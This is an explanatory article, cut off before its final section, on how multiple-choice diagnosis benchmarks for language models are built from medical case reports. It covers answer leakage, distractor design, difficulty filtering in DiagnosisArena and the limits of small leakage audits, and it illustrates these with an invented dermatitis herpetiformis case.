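# Multiple-choice diagnosis benchmarks built from clinical case reports: answer leakage, option design and the meaning of accuracy

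## How a published case becomes a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice diagnosis benchmark is a fixed set of questions for testing AI language models. Each question describes one patient and lists a few diseases, one of which is correct. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the correct disease. Many of these benchmarks are built from case reports, which are accounts of single patients that doctors publish in medical journals. The report already supplies a real patient and the correct diagnosis, so the benchmark's builder mainly has to remove the diagnosis from the text and add wrong options. This editing involves several decisions, most of which can change the score.

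### What a case report contains

*Writing a Case Report or Case Series* (Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman, 2026), an editorial for would-be authors, describes a report that follows one patient from the first symptoms through assessment, diagnosis and treatment to the outcome. Many reports begin with something unusual, such as an uncommon disease or an unexpected response to a drug. The physician William Osler, who died in 1919, advised colleagues to "Always note and record the unusual", as quoted in *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports* (Rison, Kidd and Koch, 2013). According to the editorial, common conditions can also deserve a report if they carry a lesson, and authors should settle on that lesson before they start writing. Case report writers therefore know the diagnosis, and usually the lesson, before they describe the first symptom.

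Most case reports follow a similar order. In the 13-item CARE checklist, which Rison and colleagues helped to draw up, the clinical items start with patient information, examination findings and a timeline, followed by the diagnostic assessment, then treatment and follow-up. The final diagnosis falls in the middle and gives benchmark builders a natural place to cut the report, because the text before it is mostly evidence the doctors had at the time and most of the text after it depends on their having reached the diagnosis.

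The final diagnosis also makes a convenient key (the option scored as correct) because no panel of doctors has to decide the answer. *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ClinBench, a benchmark that uses journal cases because they contain full patient details and test results, experts have reviewed the diagnoses, and the text is already anonymous. It asks about diagnosis rather than treatment because a treatment plan can have several defensible answers. The Massachusetts General Hospital case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) are especially suitable. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as puzzles that end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology, the laboratory study of tissue.

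Not every case report has a diagnosis confirmed by a test such as a biopsy. Ricks and Berebichez‐Fridman list unavailable investigations among the limitations that authors should admit. Without confirmation, the answer key is the authors' best judgment, but the benchmark scores answers against it just as it would against a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis.

### From exam questions to case reports

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) write in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* that researchers have tested diagnostic software on published cases for half a century, with the NEJM conferences, which began in 1923, as the gold standard. Language models, however, became known in medicine for their results on exam questions. The best-known set, MedQA, has 12,723 questions in English that come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination or imitate it. Most studies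 report accuracy on the 1,273 questions that its makers set aside for testing.

The first objection to exam questions was that they were unrealistic. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, argued that board exams draw on textbook knowledge, whereas doctors want help with patients who do not match the textbook. The best model they tested still missed about one in five MedQA questions, so the exam could still measure substantial improvement then.

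MedQA scores then rose until there was little room for improvement. In 2025, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) cited accuracies above 90% on MedQA as a reason to build a harder benchmark, *DiagnosisArena*. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, reported 96.86% for their best configuration, or 40 wrong answers out of 1,273. They also flagged 108 questions that may refer to a picture missing from the text version, so some of the 40 errors could be due to faulty questions. With so few errors left, MedQA can hardly distinguish one good model from another.

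Scores near the ceiling are more a feature of MedQA than of exams in general. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found that the best models scored about eleven percentage points lower on MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, than on MedQA. Builders who only wanted a harder test could have stayed with exams, and some did. Case reports also offered longer and less tidy material. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 371 tokens (roughly, words and numbers) per question in their journal-based set, against 137 in MedQA. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026), which used cases from both MedQA and DiagnosisArena, likewise calls the case reports longer and "less templated". It is less certain that extra length makes a question more like clinical work, because an author who knew the answer chose what to include.

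### The steps, with an invented patient

The following example illustrates the pipeline with an invented patient, case report and question. The patient has dermatitis herpetiformis, a real disease that causes an intensely itchy, blistering rash and is linked to gluten sensitivity.

Builders start by collecting case reports, either from a few journals or in bulk from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Liu and colleagues gathered about 40,000 English-language case articles there and kept around 4,000 that had images and all the sections they needed. Some builders restrict the dates. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used only reports from the first half of 2025 to limit contamination, the presence of the case or question in the model's training data.

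In the next step, extraction, a person or program copies out the part of the report that describes the patient. This becomes the vignette, the text that the test-taker will see. Liu and colleagues hired 30 medical undergraduates to do this. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model, which was instructed to choose a cutoff in the report beyond which the text would give the diagnosis away. *DiagTrace* (2026), an interactive benchmark, also uses a model, prompting it to extract an initial presentation "that does not reveal the final diagnosis" and to mark any revealing passage for separate handling.

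Case reports mention their diagnosis freely, so the builder has to delete it, along with whatever followed from it. *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used a model to remove explicit references to the final diagnosis and everything about the patient's condition or treatment after the diagnosis. Here is the same operation on the invented report, with the three most revealing sentences in bold.

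| Raw report (invented) | Cleaned vignette | Reason for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A 36-year-old woman had had intensely itchy blisters on both elbows and knees for eight months. | A 36-year-old woman had had intensely itchy blisters on both elbows and knees for eight months. | |
| She also described bloating and loose stools over several years. | She also described bloating and loose stools over several years. | |
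| The blisters were small and stood in groups among scratch marks. Her mouth was clear. | The blisters were small and stood in groups among scratch marks. Her mouth was clear. | |
| We considered bullous pemphigoid, linear IgA disease and scabies. | – | Lists the rival diagnoses |
| **A skin biopsy showed granular deposits of the antibody IgA just beneath the outer layer of the skin.** | – | Biopsy result |
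| **We diagnosed dermatitis herpetiformis.** | – | Names the disease |
| **She began a gluten-free diet, and a year later she had no blisters.** | – | Recovery on a treatment specific to the disease |

All three bold sentences could cause answer leakage, which occurs when something in a test item lets a test-taker find the correct answer without the reasoning the item is meant to test. The sentence that names the disease has to be removed, and so does the one about the recovery, because doctors prescribed the diet based on the diagnosis.

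Whether to include the biopsy is harder to decide. A doctor would have seen the result before naming the disease, so in that sense it is fair evidence, but it also nearly settles the diagnosis. If the vignette includes it, the question tests knowledge of what granular IgA means rather than the ability to suspect the disease from the rash and the history. Benchmark builders differ on whether to include such results. Liu and colleagues keep the complete test results, including tissue and genetic findings. One of their sample questions reports a fusion of two genes, HIPK2 and YAP1, and one of its options is a lung disease "with HIPK2-YAP1 fusion mutation".

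The line about bloating and loose stools stays in after cleaning because it neither names a disease nor comes from after the diagnosis. But bowel trouble is a clue to gluten sensitivity, and a doctor writing up a rash might well have left it out without knowing the diagnosis. Such clues are hindsight leakage, meaning facts that were recorded, selected or worded by someone who already knew the diagnosis. A rule that deletes the disease name will not remove them.

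The builder then sets the key as a short, unambiguous name, here "dermatitis herpetiformis", and adds the distractors, which are the wrong options. An obvious source is the report's own list of rival diagnoses, here bullous pemphigoid and linear IgA disease, which are also blistering diseases in which the immune system attacks the skin, and scabies, a mite infestation that also itches badly. Liu and colleagues took five distractors from each report's discussion, had the model GPT-5 propose five plausible diagnoses, and merged the two lists. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) describes a radiology set that starts from the experts' list of possible diagnoses and, if the list is long enough, keeps the four wrong ones that models most often mistake for the correct diagnosis. Distractors can also come from outside the report. Perets and colleagues searched a catalogue of diagnosis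 codes for names close in meaning to the key, and Zhu and colleagues reused wrong answers that models had given to the same case.

A distractor must also be wrong. "Duhring's disease" could not be a distractor for the invented patient, because it is an older name for dermatitis herpetiformis. The pathology benchmark *CaseScope* (2026) formally sorts diagnoses into exclusion groups and never takes the key and a distractor from the same group. These groups consist of synonyms, variants of one disease and pairs that look the same under the standard tissue stain.

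Benchmark builders then shuffle the options so that the position of the key carries no information. After a shuffle, the invented question reads: *What is the most likely diagnosis? A. Linear IgA disease. B. Scabies. C. Dermatitis herpetiformis. D. Bullous pemphigoid.* The key is C. *CaseScope* also rotates the options through different positions and counts how many rotations a model gets right, to show whether its answer depends on the order.

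Someone should then review the finished items, but the amount of review varies widely. For ClinBench, students checked the questions and practising physicians inspected a sample, sending faults back for correction. Wang and colleagues used 239 physicians. Wu and colleagues had a second language model screen their cases, and four physicians read 100 of the 14,489 that remained. A sample of that size will expose a common fault but can miss a rare one. Even if all 100 were clean, up to about 3% of the cases, or more than 400, could still be faulty.

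To score a multiple-choice question, benchmark builders can ask the model for a letter, or they can compute the probability it assigns to each of the four diagnoses as a continuation of the text and take the highest. Perets and colleagues used the second method for most of their models. Builders who ask for a letter also need a rule for replies that contain no usable one. Freyer and colleagues allowed retries and then counted such failures as errors. The resulting accuracy needs to be compared with chance. With k options, random guessing would be right 1/k of the time, which is 25% for the invented question and 10% for a question with ten options. ClinBench questions have 6 to 10 options, and guessing would be right about 12% of the time.

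The same vignette can also be used in a free-response form, without options, where the model must name the disease itself. A reply of "Duhring's disease" would then be correct, even though its wording is almost entirely different from the key's. Exact text matching would reject that reply, so benchmark builders usually use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the free-text diagnosis matches the key. Wu and colleagues offer no options and score every answer this way.

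### The main benchmarks

Some cases need little conversion because journals already publish them as quizzes. The author template for *Photo Quiz*, a feature of the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), has five blank options and a placeholder heading, "Title That Doesn't Give Away The Answer". Two larger quiz series have become benchmarks. Each item in the NEJM Image Challenge has a medical image, a question, five options and often a few lines about the patient. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) used the 948 cases published by the end of 2023. Buckley and colleagues counted 230 challenges that had an image and no text beyond the question. The JAMA Clinical Challenge, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals, gives a longer case with four options and a discussion of why each is right or wrong.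 Chen and colleagues collected 1,524 of these and removed the images to test text-only models. In both series the distractors come with the published quiz, so the benchmark builder doesn't choose them or control their quality.

| Benchmark | Source of cases | Number of cases | Options | Free-response version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | Journal quiz, 2005–2023 | 948 | 5 | No |
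| JAMA Clinical Challenge | Journal quiz, 2013–2023 | 1,524 | 4 | No |
| NEJM case conferences | One hospital's conferences, 2013–2023 | 302 | None | Only form |
| CUPCase | BMC case reports, 2012–2020 | 3,562 | 4 | Yes |
| DiagnosisArena | Ten leading medical journals | 1,113 | 4 | Yes, the main form |
| MedCaseReasoning | PubMed Central, 2005–2025 | 14,489 (897 for testing) | None | Only form |
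| ClinBench | PubMed Central | 2,014 | 6–10 | No |
| LiveClin | PubMed Central, 2025 | 1,407 (6,605 questions) | 10 | No |

The rows are not strictly comparable because some of the questions are not about diagnosis. Some JAMA items use the question "What would you do next?", and LiveClin has several questions about each patient, which go on to cover treatment and complications. The format is still changing. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) introduced ClinMM-Bench, which presents each of 1,089 cases from PubMed Central over about five rounds of dialogue, with the model revising its diagnosis as it receives new findings and images.

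## Which cases get into the benchmark

Every case in these benchmarks has passed two rounds of selection. Doctors and journal editors decide which cases to publish, and benchmark builders then decide which of those reports to keep. Both rounds tend to favour difficult cases, and some builders measure difficulty with the same models they later score.

### What journals publish

An editor has little reason to publish an ordinary case of an ordinary disease. The invented patient with dermatitis herpetiformis would be unlikely to get into a journal, because itchy blisters on the elbows and knees are typical of the disease. A patient who had the same disease only on the palms would be more likely to be written up. Selection for publication can therefore make a set of cases harder to diagnose, even when the diseases in it stay the same.

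Journals also mostly publish solved cases. Some clinic patients never receive a firm diagnosis, and others recover before anyone finds the cause. Their cases have no correct answer to score against, so benchmark builders would exclude them even if a journal published them. The benchmarks therefore rarely test whether a model can recognise that the evidence does not settle the diagnosis.

The choice of journals narrows the selection further. For DiagnosisArena, Zhu and colleagues looked for detailed, challenging reports in ten high-impact journals. The final 1,113 cases span 28 specialties, but 84% come from three journals: 488 from *JAMA*, 254 from *Cell* (better known for laboratory biology) and 192 from *Annals of Internal Medicine*. *European Urology* supplied four. Other builders have narrowed their sets in different ways. For example, Liu and colleagues' image requirement tends to exclude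 diseases that doctors recognise from the history or a blood test.

### How DiagnosisArena selects its cases

Zhu and colleagues collected 4,175 reports and deleted the sections on treatment and outcome. They then used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the remaining text into case information, physical examination, diagnostic tests and final diagnosis. The final diagnosis became the answer key, and they then applied four filters to the cases.

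| Step | Rule | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Case reports from ten journals | 4,175 |
| Difficulty filter | Drop the case if GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Baichuan-M1 solves it in either of two attempts | No figure |
| AI review | Keep the case only if every AI reviewer finds enough clues to support the diagnosis | 1,783 |
| Consensus filter | Drop the case if eight attempts by DeepSeek-R1 reach no consensus on a relevant diagnosis | No figure |
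| Physician review | Drop the case if information is missing or the diagnosis is ambiguous | 1,113 |

About 27% of the reports remained after filtering. The difficulty filter and the AI review together removed 2,392 cases, and the last two steps removed another 670. Zhu and colleagues do not break down these totals, so it is unclear how many cases were removed because they were easy and how many because an AI reviewer rejected them.

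Models were then tested in free response, each listing five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. GPT-4o, the LLM judge, marked each diagnosis as identical to the correct one, a broader category that includes it, or neither. Only an identical diagnosis counted as correct. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 51.12%.

| Model | Part in the selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | None | 51.12% |
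| o1 | AI reviewer | 31.09% |
| QwQ-32B | None | 25.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AI reviewer, consensus filter | 17.79% |
| Baichuan-M1 | Difficulty filter | Below 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficulty filter, AI reviewer | About 4% |

DeepSeek-V3's score is calculated from the reported 13.66% gap between it and DeepSeek-R1, read as percentage points. The two models with the lowest scores in the table were also used to remove easy cases, which may have lowered their scores. They may also be weaker models than o3, and the table is not enough to separate the two explanations.

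### What filtering does to the scores

A small example shows how much the filter alone can change scores. Two equally good models, A and B, each solve 60 of 100 published cases. Both solve the same 45, and each solves 15 that the other misses. A builder then removes every case that A solved.

| Cases | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 45 | 0 |
| Only A solves | 15 | 0 |
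| Only B solves | 15 | 15 |
| Neither solves | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** |
| **Score of A** | **60%** | **0%** |
| **Score of B** | **60%** | **37.5%** |

Model A now scores zero, although it is exactly as good as B. Even a clearly worse model can outscore A. If model C solves only 40 of the original 100 cases, and 8 of these are among the 40 that A missed, C scores 20% on the filtered set.

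Real filter models still score above zero on the remaining cases, because they can give different answers to the same case on different attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a case on each attempt, the case stays in the benchmark after two independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)². Suppose that A has a 90% chance on 50 of the cases, a 50% chance on 30 and no chance on the other 20. Its expected score on all 100 is still 60%. After two attempts at each case, about 28 cases remain: 0.5 from the first group, 7.5 from the second and all 20 from the third. On a fresh attempt A would solve about 4.2 of those 28, or 15%, which is a quarter of its original score even though its ability has not changed.

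Models not used in the filter also score lower after filtering, as B did, and their scores drop more if they tend to fail on the same cases as the filter models. This complicates comparisons between them. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, so R1 may have inherited some of V3's strengths, and the filter removed the cases where V3 showed them. OpenAI's o1 and o3 may also share strengths with GPT-4o. Nobody can work out the size of either effect from the published scores.

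The filter can also affect conclusions about how models reason. Zhu and colleagues describe a man in his mid-60s with a mobile strand of tissue near the outlet of the heart's left ventricle. The correct answer was accessory mitral valve tissue, a rare malformation, but DeepSeek-R1 ranked papillary fibroelastoma, a benign heart tumour, first. From this case they conclude that models favour common diseases instead of following the clues. But the filter had already removed every case in which a common disease was the right answer and one of the three filter models named it. Guessing the more common disease would therefore score poorly on the remaining cases even if it worked well on the original 4,175.

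For the same reason, o3's 51.12% is not an estimate of how often it would solve published cases in general. The score corresponds to about 569 correct answers. Accuracy on all 4,175 reports would have been 14% if o3 had failed every case that the filters removed, and 87% if it had solved them all. The true figure is probably well above 14%, since many of the removed cases were easy enough for GPT-4o, but the published numbers do not narrow the range much. *MedCEG* (2025), a paper on medical reasoning models, calls DiagnosisArena "a more authentic assessment" of diagnostic reasoning, partly because its cases come from leading journals. The cases are real, but they are not a representative sample of what those journals publish, let alone of the cases seen in a clinic.

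### How valid hard cases drop out

The difficulty filter removes cases that are easy for models, and the consensus filter can remove cases that are hard but sound.

The filter drops cases that are too hard for DeepSeek-R1 along with defective ones, because both can produce the same pattern of failures. Suppose a case contains all the evidence a specialist would need, but DeepSeek-R1 has only a 20% chance of coming close to the diagnosis on each attempt. If consensus means that at least five of the eight attempts must come close, the case has about a 1% chance of staying in. A case with a missing test result could fail just as often.

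The exact rule is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues do not define consensus, and their introduction attributes the eight samples to "frontier LLMs" rather than to DeepSeek-R1 alone. It is also unclear how close to the key the agreed diagnosis had to be. The case of the accessory mitral valve tissue stayed in, although none of the five diagnoses in DeepSeek-R1's printed answer comes near the key. Perhaps its other attempts went better, or perhaps the attempts only had to agree with each other. If agreement was enough, a hard case could still be excluded whenever the guesses were scattered.

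The AI review can also remove sound cases, because a single objection excludes a case. Zhu and colleagues name six models as their AI experts. If all six reviewed every case and each independently rejected 5% of the sound ones, the panel would remove 26% of them. The loss would be smaller if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

Removing the easiest cases and some of the hardest may leave many that models get nearly right without matching the key exactly. One DiagnosisArena key is Richter's transformation "presenting as a penile ulcer". In Richter's transformation, a slow-growing leukaemia turns into an aggressive lymphoma, so a model that answered only "lymphoma" would have the right broad category but score nothing.

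Another group's results are consistent with this. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnostic system built on GPT-5.1 on 138 DiagnosisArena cases. The system gave an exactly matching diagnosis in 32% of cases and at least a relevant one in 75%, according to the LLM judge. It had to request test results instead of receiving them at the start, so some of its near misses may be due to tests it never ordered.

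### The builders' reasons

Zhu and colleagues had good reasons to filter. Models were already scoring near the maximum on MedQA, and they would soon have done the same on a new benchmark full of easy cases. With those cases removed, even o3 failed to solve almost half the set. This makes the benchmark more useful for comparing future models that took no part in the selection. However, the scores of the models used for filtering still aren't comparable with the rest, and no model's score measures how often it would solve published cases in general.

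Results from ClinBench suggest that case reports can distinguish between models without a filter for cases that models have failed. ClinBench's main selection rules do not depend on whether a model had failed the case. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and found a performance gap of 18.8 points on ClinBench, against 6.1 on MedQA. Some of that gap may come from ClinBench's larger number of options, or from distractors that GPT-5 helped to write.

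Zhu and colleagues also aimed to keep cases that require reasoning and exclude those that a model can solve from memory. A model's failure on a case is weak evidence that the case requires reasoning. The model may have reasoned badly, but the disease may also barely appear in its training data, or the answer key may be wrong.

A difficulty filter concentrates cases with wrong keys. Suppose that 4 of the 100 cases in the example above have a key that no reader could reach from the text. Unless either model matches one of those keys by luck, all 4 survive the filter, and their share rises from 4% of the original set to 10% of the 40 cases that remain. Filtering for difficulty therefore makes a later quality check more necessary, which is the best argument for the consensus filter and the physician review.

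Those checks did not catch everything. Luo and colleagues went through 150 DiagnosisArena cases by hand and discarded 12, or 8%, because they thought the key was wrong or out of reach. They describe three of them:

- A man in his 90s had abdominal pain that spread to his back, and a scan showed a large aneurysm of the aorta. The key was "pacemaker pseudofusion", a finding on his electrocardiogram that does not explain the pain.
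- A 57-year-old man had a lung infection. The key named a particular species group of bacteria and a resistance gene, while the case text supported only a drug-resistant infection from a much broader class.
- A 36-year-old woman had pelvic pain, and the key was a rare tumour of the fallopian tube. Luo and colleagues argued from the tissue stains that she had a uterine fibroid.

The first two faults are clear from the case text. The third is a disagreement with the published report's diagnosis, so it is a less certain example of a wrong answer key. If the 150 cases were typical, about 90 of the 1,113 would have a similar problem, and a perfect diagnostician would score only around 92%.

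Benchmark builders could answer much of the objection to filtering by publishing each model's scores on both the unfiltered and the filtered cases. They could also leave the models used for filtering out of the ranking and report how many cases each step removed.

### Later scores on DiagnosisArena

Researchers have continued to use the benchmark with newer models, but their results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own medical model, gives 45.57% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 42.08% for MedXIAOHE, 26.45% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 20.87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2's score is lower than that of the older o3, more likely because the prompts or scoring differed than because GPT-5.2 is worse at diagnosis.

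Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Sage-Med*, report DiagnosisArena scores of 44.59% for Baichuan-M3 and 38.03% for AntAngelMed, both medical models. Their weakest models score between 22% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They therefore probably used the benchmark's multiple-choice version, and their scores should not be compared with the free-response scores.

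Luo and colleagues report lower results with GPT-5.1, at 19% to 23% for the standard reasoning methods and 32% for their own. Their models were first given only the symptoms and physical examination and had to request each test, which makes the task harder than the original. They also found that when an LLM judge marked the same ten answers five times, its marks varied on four of them.

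## When the case text gives away the diagnosis

Filtering for difficulty tends to lower scores, while clues left in the vignette raise them because a model can choose the correct answer without working out what is wrong with the patient. In explicit leakage, the plainest form, the vignette still contains the name of the disease or a recognisable variant of it. Benchmark builders know about this problem, and many check for it. They pay less attention to hindsight leakage, in which text written after the diagnosis helps a model identify it. The most detailed evidence on hindsight leakage comes from hospital records, where deleting disease names hardly reduced the advantage that models got from such text.

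### Names left in the vignette

Doctors can refer to one disease in many ways, so deleting its name from a case report may miss other references to it. The radiology benchmark in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, which comes from the online teaching collection Eurorad, checks for these references at three levels. Here is each level applied to the invented patient with dermatitis herpetiformis.

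| What remains in the vignette | Example | Would a search for the key find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The name itself, or its standard form in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) | "typical of dermatitis herpetiformis" | Yes |
| A synonym, an abbreviation or an eponym (a name taken from a person) | "DH", "Duhring's disease" | No |
| An uncertain mention | "rule out DH", "?Duhring's", "possible dermatitis herpetiformis" | Only if the writer spelled it out |

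The builders used a prompt to screen each clinical history for all three and removed 137 cases.

The debatable part of this scheme is its treatment of uncertain mentions of the diagnosis. A scan request often includes the referring doctor's suspicion, so "rule out X" can be genuine evidence from before the diagnosis, and a radiologist would normally see it. But many such suspicions turn out to be wrong in the clinic, and someone writing up a solved case has little reason to include the wrong ones. If only the correct ones are kept, "rule out X" reliably signals that the answer is X. Removing these cases is safer, but the benchmark then can't test whether a mistaken referral would mislead a model.

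A disease name can also belong in the vignette. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, removed pieces of evidence from patient records and measured how the model's preference among the listed diagnoses changed. Their clearest example comes from DDXPlus, a dataset of structured patient records rather than case reports. The correct diagnosis was myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, and the family history also named it. They scored each diagnosis by the logarithm of the probability the model gave its option letter, and defined the margin as the correct diagnosis's score minus its closest rival's. Removing the family history reduced the margin by 9.50 for Qwen2.5-7B, which still ranked myasthenia gravis first, and by 6.13 for BioMistral-7B, which then ranked it second. If these are natural logarithms, a fall of 6.13 means that the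 ratio of the correct diagnosis's probability to its closest rival's shrank by a factor of about 460.

Liao and colleagues picked these as representative examples, so the numbers are not averages. They also consider the family history clinically relevant, and it is something a doctor would ask about. Deleting every occurrence of the name therefore removes real evidence, but keeping it leaves in a very strong cue. For CUPCase and MedCaseReasoning, the case-report sets in the same study, they avoided evidence sentences that directly reveal the final diagnosis. They don't report how many they found, so this may have been only a precaution.

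### Human readers and automatic masks

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedReaMM*, had people check every case. MedReaMM is a free-response benchmark of 625 cases with images, mostly from leading medical journals. Three medical students compared each case with the original publication and looked for three faults:

- the main diagnosis appears in the patient's record or in an image caption;
- a caption interprets the image instead of only identifying it;
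- an image dates from after the diagnosis, for example one that shows the patient's recovery.

The builders removed any case that at least two students flagged. They could also drop a single non-essential image and keep the rest of the case. Two senior physicians later checked whether the text of the remaining cases matched the source and supported the diagnosis.

The students did not always agree. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two people always agree, was 0.68, which Wei and colleagues call substantial. If each student flagged one case in ten, for example, a kappa of 0.68 would mean that a second student agreed with about seven in ten of the first student's flags. Leakage is partly a matter of judgment, even for readers who have the full publication.

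The two-flag rule also misses some leaking cases. If each student independently spots 70% of them, at least two students will flag 78%. Removing a case after a single flag would catch 97%, but it would also discard every sound case that any student misjudged. That might be acceptable if the supply of case reports is large.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2026) relied more on software to build *MMRareBench*. They started from 14,700 case reports in PubMed Central and ended with 1,756 questions about 403 rare diseases. The questions cover diagnosis (in free response), treatment, image comparison and the choice of further tests. For the diagnosis questions, they masked the reports in three steps. They first removed the title, abstract and conclusion. They then used a placeholder to replace the diagnosis and every alias listed for it in Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases. Finally, they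 replaced the captions of figures and tables with another placeholder. Using Orphanet's aliases solves much of the synonym problem, at least for diseases with a good entry there.

After a model had written the questions, an automated audit removed about 30% of them. That figure includes items with a faulty data format or damaged images, so it is not a leakage rate, and Ning and colleagues give no separate figure for leakage. They mention a time cut-off only for the questions about further tests. In the diagnosis questions, masking the name of the disease would leave a sentence about a successful gluten-free diet unless another step removed it.

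### How much a sample of 35 can show

CUPCase is a useful example of a small audit because Perets and colleagues reported a failure as well as a success. In their first prompt, they told GPT-4o-mini to find the final diagnosis in the text and delete every explicit reference to it. After tuning the prompt on earlier samples, they read 35 randomly chosen cases, about 1% of the set. The model identified the diagnosis correctly and removed the follow-up treatment in all 35, but 5 of the cleaned texts (14%) still named the disease.

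If the whole set had the same rate, about 510 of the 3,562 cases would have contained their own answer. Because the sample had only 35 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 30%, or from 170 to almost 1,100 cases.

The builders then ran a second prompt that included the diagnosis, so the model only had to look for a name it had been given. In a new random sample of 35 cases, no text explicitly mentioned the diagnosis. This is clearly better than 5 in 35, but the full set may still contain leaks. If a share *p* of all cases leaks, the chance of drawing 35 clean ones is (1 − *p*)³⁵, which equals 5% when *p* is 8.2%. A true rate of about 8%, or some 290 cases, is therefore still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level.

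| Cases checked, none leaking | 95% upper limit on the leakage rate | Possible leaking cases out of 3,562 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | About 290 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 105 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 35 |

The number of cases that still name the disease is probably well below 290. If the second prompt fixed nine out of ten of the remaining leaks, about 50 such cases (1.4% of the total) would remain, and a sample of 35 would include none of them 61% of the time.

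Leakage at the upper limit would change the scores modestly. If a model solves a share *a* of the clean cases and always uses a leaked name when there is one, its measured accuracy is *a* + *p*(1 − *a*), where *p* is the share of cases with a leaked name. With *p* at 8.2%, a model that would score 50% without leakage scores about 54%. Explicit leakage also narrows the gap between models, because a weak model has more wrong answers to correct. A score of 20% rises to 26.6%, while a score of 80% rises to 81.6%.

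Sampling is also an odd choice when a computer could search all 3,562 texts for the correct answer in seconds. Human readers could then concentrate on the forms of leakage that a search misses, which can be common. *Note2Narr*, from another field, describes a system that expands counsellors' brief notes on students into longer narratives. An exact search found no complete diagnostic label in any narrative, but a looser search for a severity term close to a term for the student's condition (as in "moderate depression") found a match for 14 of 224 students, or 6%. Phrases such as "diagnosed with" appeared for 47 students, though these may not all have revealed the right label.

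### Evidence from before and after the decision

Even with every form of the name removed, the vignette can still describe things that doctors did because they had made the diagnosis, or were about to. The invented report might also say that the doctors ordered a blood test for coeliac disease (the bowel disease caused by gluten), took the biopsy from normal-looking skin next to a blister, and prescribed dapsone, a drug that typically stops the itch of dermatitis herpetiformis within days. Each of these details shows that the doctors had dermatitis herpetiformis in mind.

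Whether a fact is fair to include depends on the decision point, the moment at which the question asks for a diagnosis. The table compares two decision points for the invented patient.

| Fact in the report | Fair at the first visit? | Fair once the biopsy result is back? |
|---|---|---|
| Itchy blisters on elbows and knees for eight months | Yes | Yes |
| Bloating and loose stools for several years | If a doctor would ask any patient with this rash | If a doctor would ask any patient with this rash |
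| The doctors ordered a blood test for coeliac disease | No | Yes, but it reveals their suspicion |
| The biopsy showed granular IgA | No | Yes |
| Dapsone stopped the itching | No | Only if the doctors tried it before they had the result |
| The blisters disappeared on a gluten-free diet | No | No |

A test order can point to the diagnosis even if the benchmark's builder deletes the result. A doctor who orders a test for coeliac disease, for example, has already thought of that diagnosis. A model that reads the order benefits from the doctor's reasoning, even though the question is supposed to measure the model's own. Builders can easily overlook this and may leave the order in because it came before the diagnosis.

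No cut-off date can stop the bowel symptoms from hinting at the diagnosis, because the patient had them long before the first visit. An author who knows the diagnosis is more likely to mention them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of patients with dermatitis herpetiformis have bowel trouble, against 10% of patients with each of the other three diseases on the list. The symptom is weak evidence, because it is only twice as common in patients with the correct diagnosis. If the four diseases are equally likely beforehand, learning about the symptom raises the probability of dermatitis herpetiformis from 25% to 40%.

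Suppose that authors mention bowel trouble in 90% of the dermatitis herpetiformis cases that have it, but in only 20% of the other cases that have it. Bowel trouble then appears in 18% of the reports on dermatitis herpetiformis and 2% of the rest, a ninefold difference, and the same calculation gives 75%. The patients are identical in both versions. The additional evidence comes entirely from the authors' choice of what to write down, and a model that has read many case reports could learn this association without learning the reason for it.

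*CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how far accuracy depends on a few important clues. Four clinicians chose 40 complex rare cases from a collection of case reports and produced five versions of each. The first was the full text, the second left out only the name of the diagnosis, the third also left out the strongest clue, and the fourth left out the two strongest clues. For the fifth, the most abstract, they removed or generalised details such as the patient's age, the timing of events and disease-specific findings. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% (38 cases) to 32.5% (13 cases) as information became scarce.

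The fall in accuracy when the strongest clue is removed is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure leakage. That clue may be a biopsy result that any doctor would have used, and removing good evidence should make diagnosis harder. Separating the two effects requires a version of the case that contains only what doctors had recorded before they knew the diagnosis, and case reports almost never come with one.

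### An experiment with hospital records

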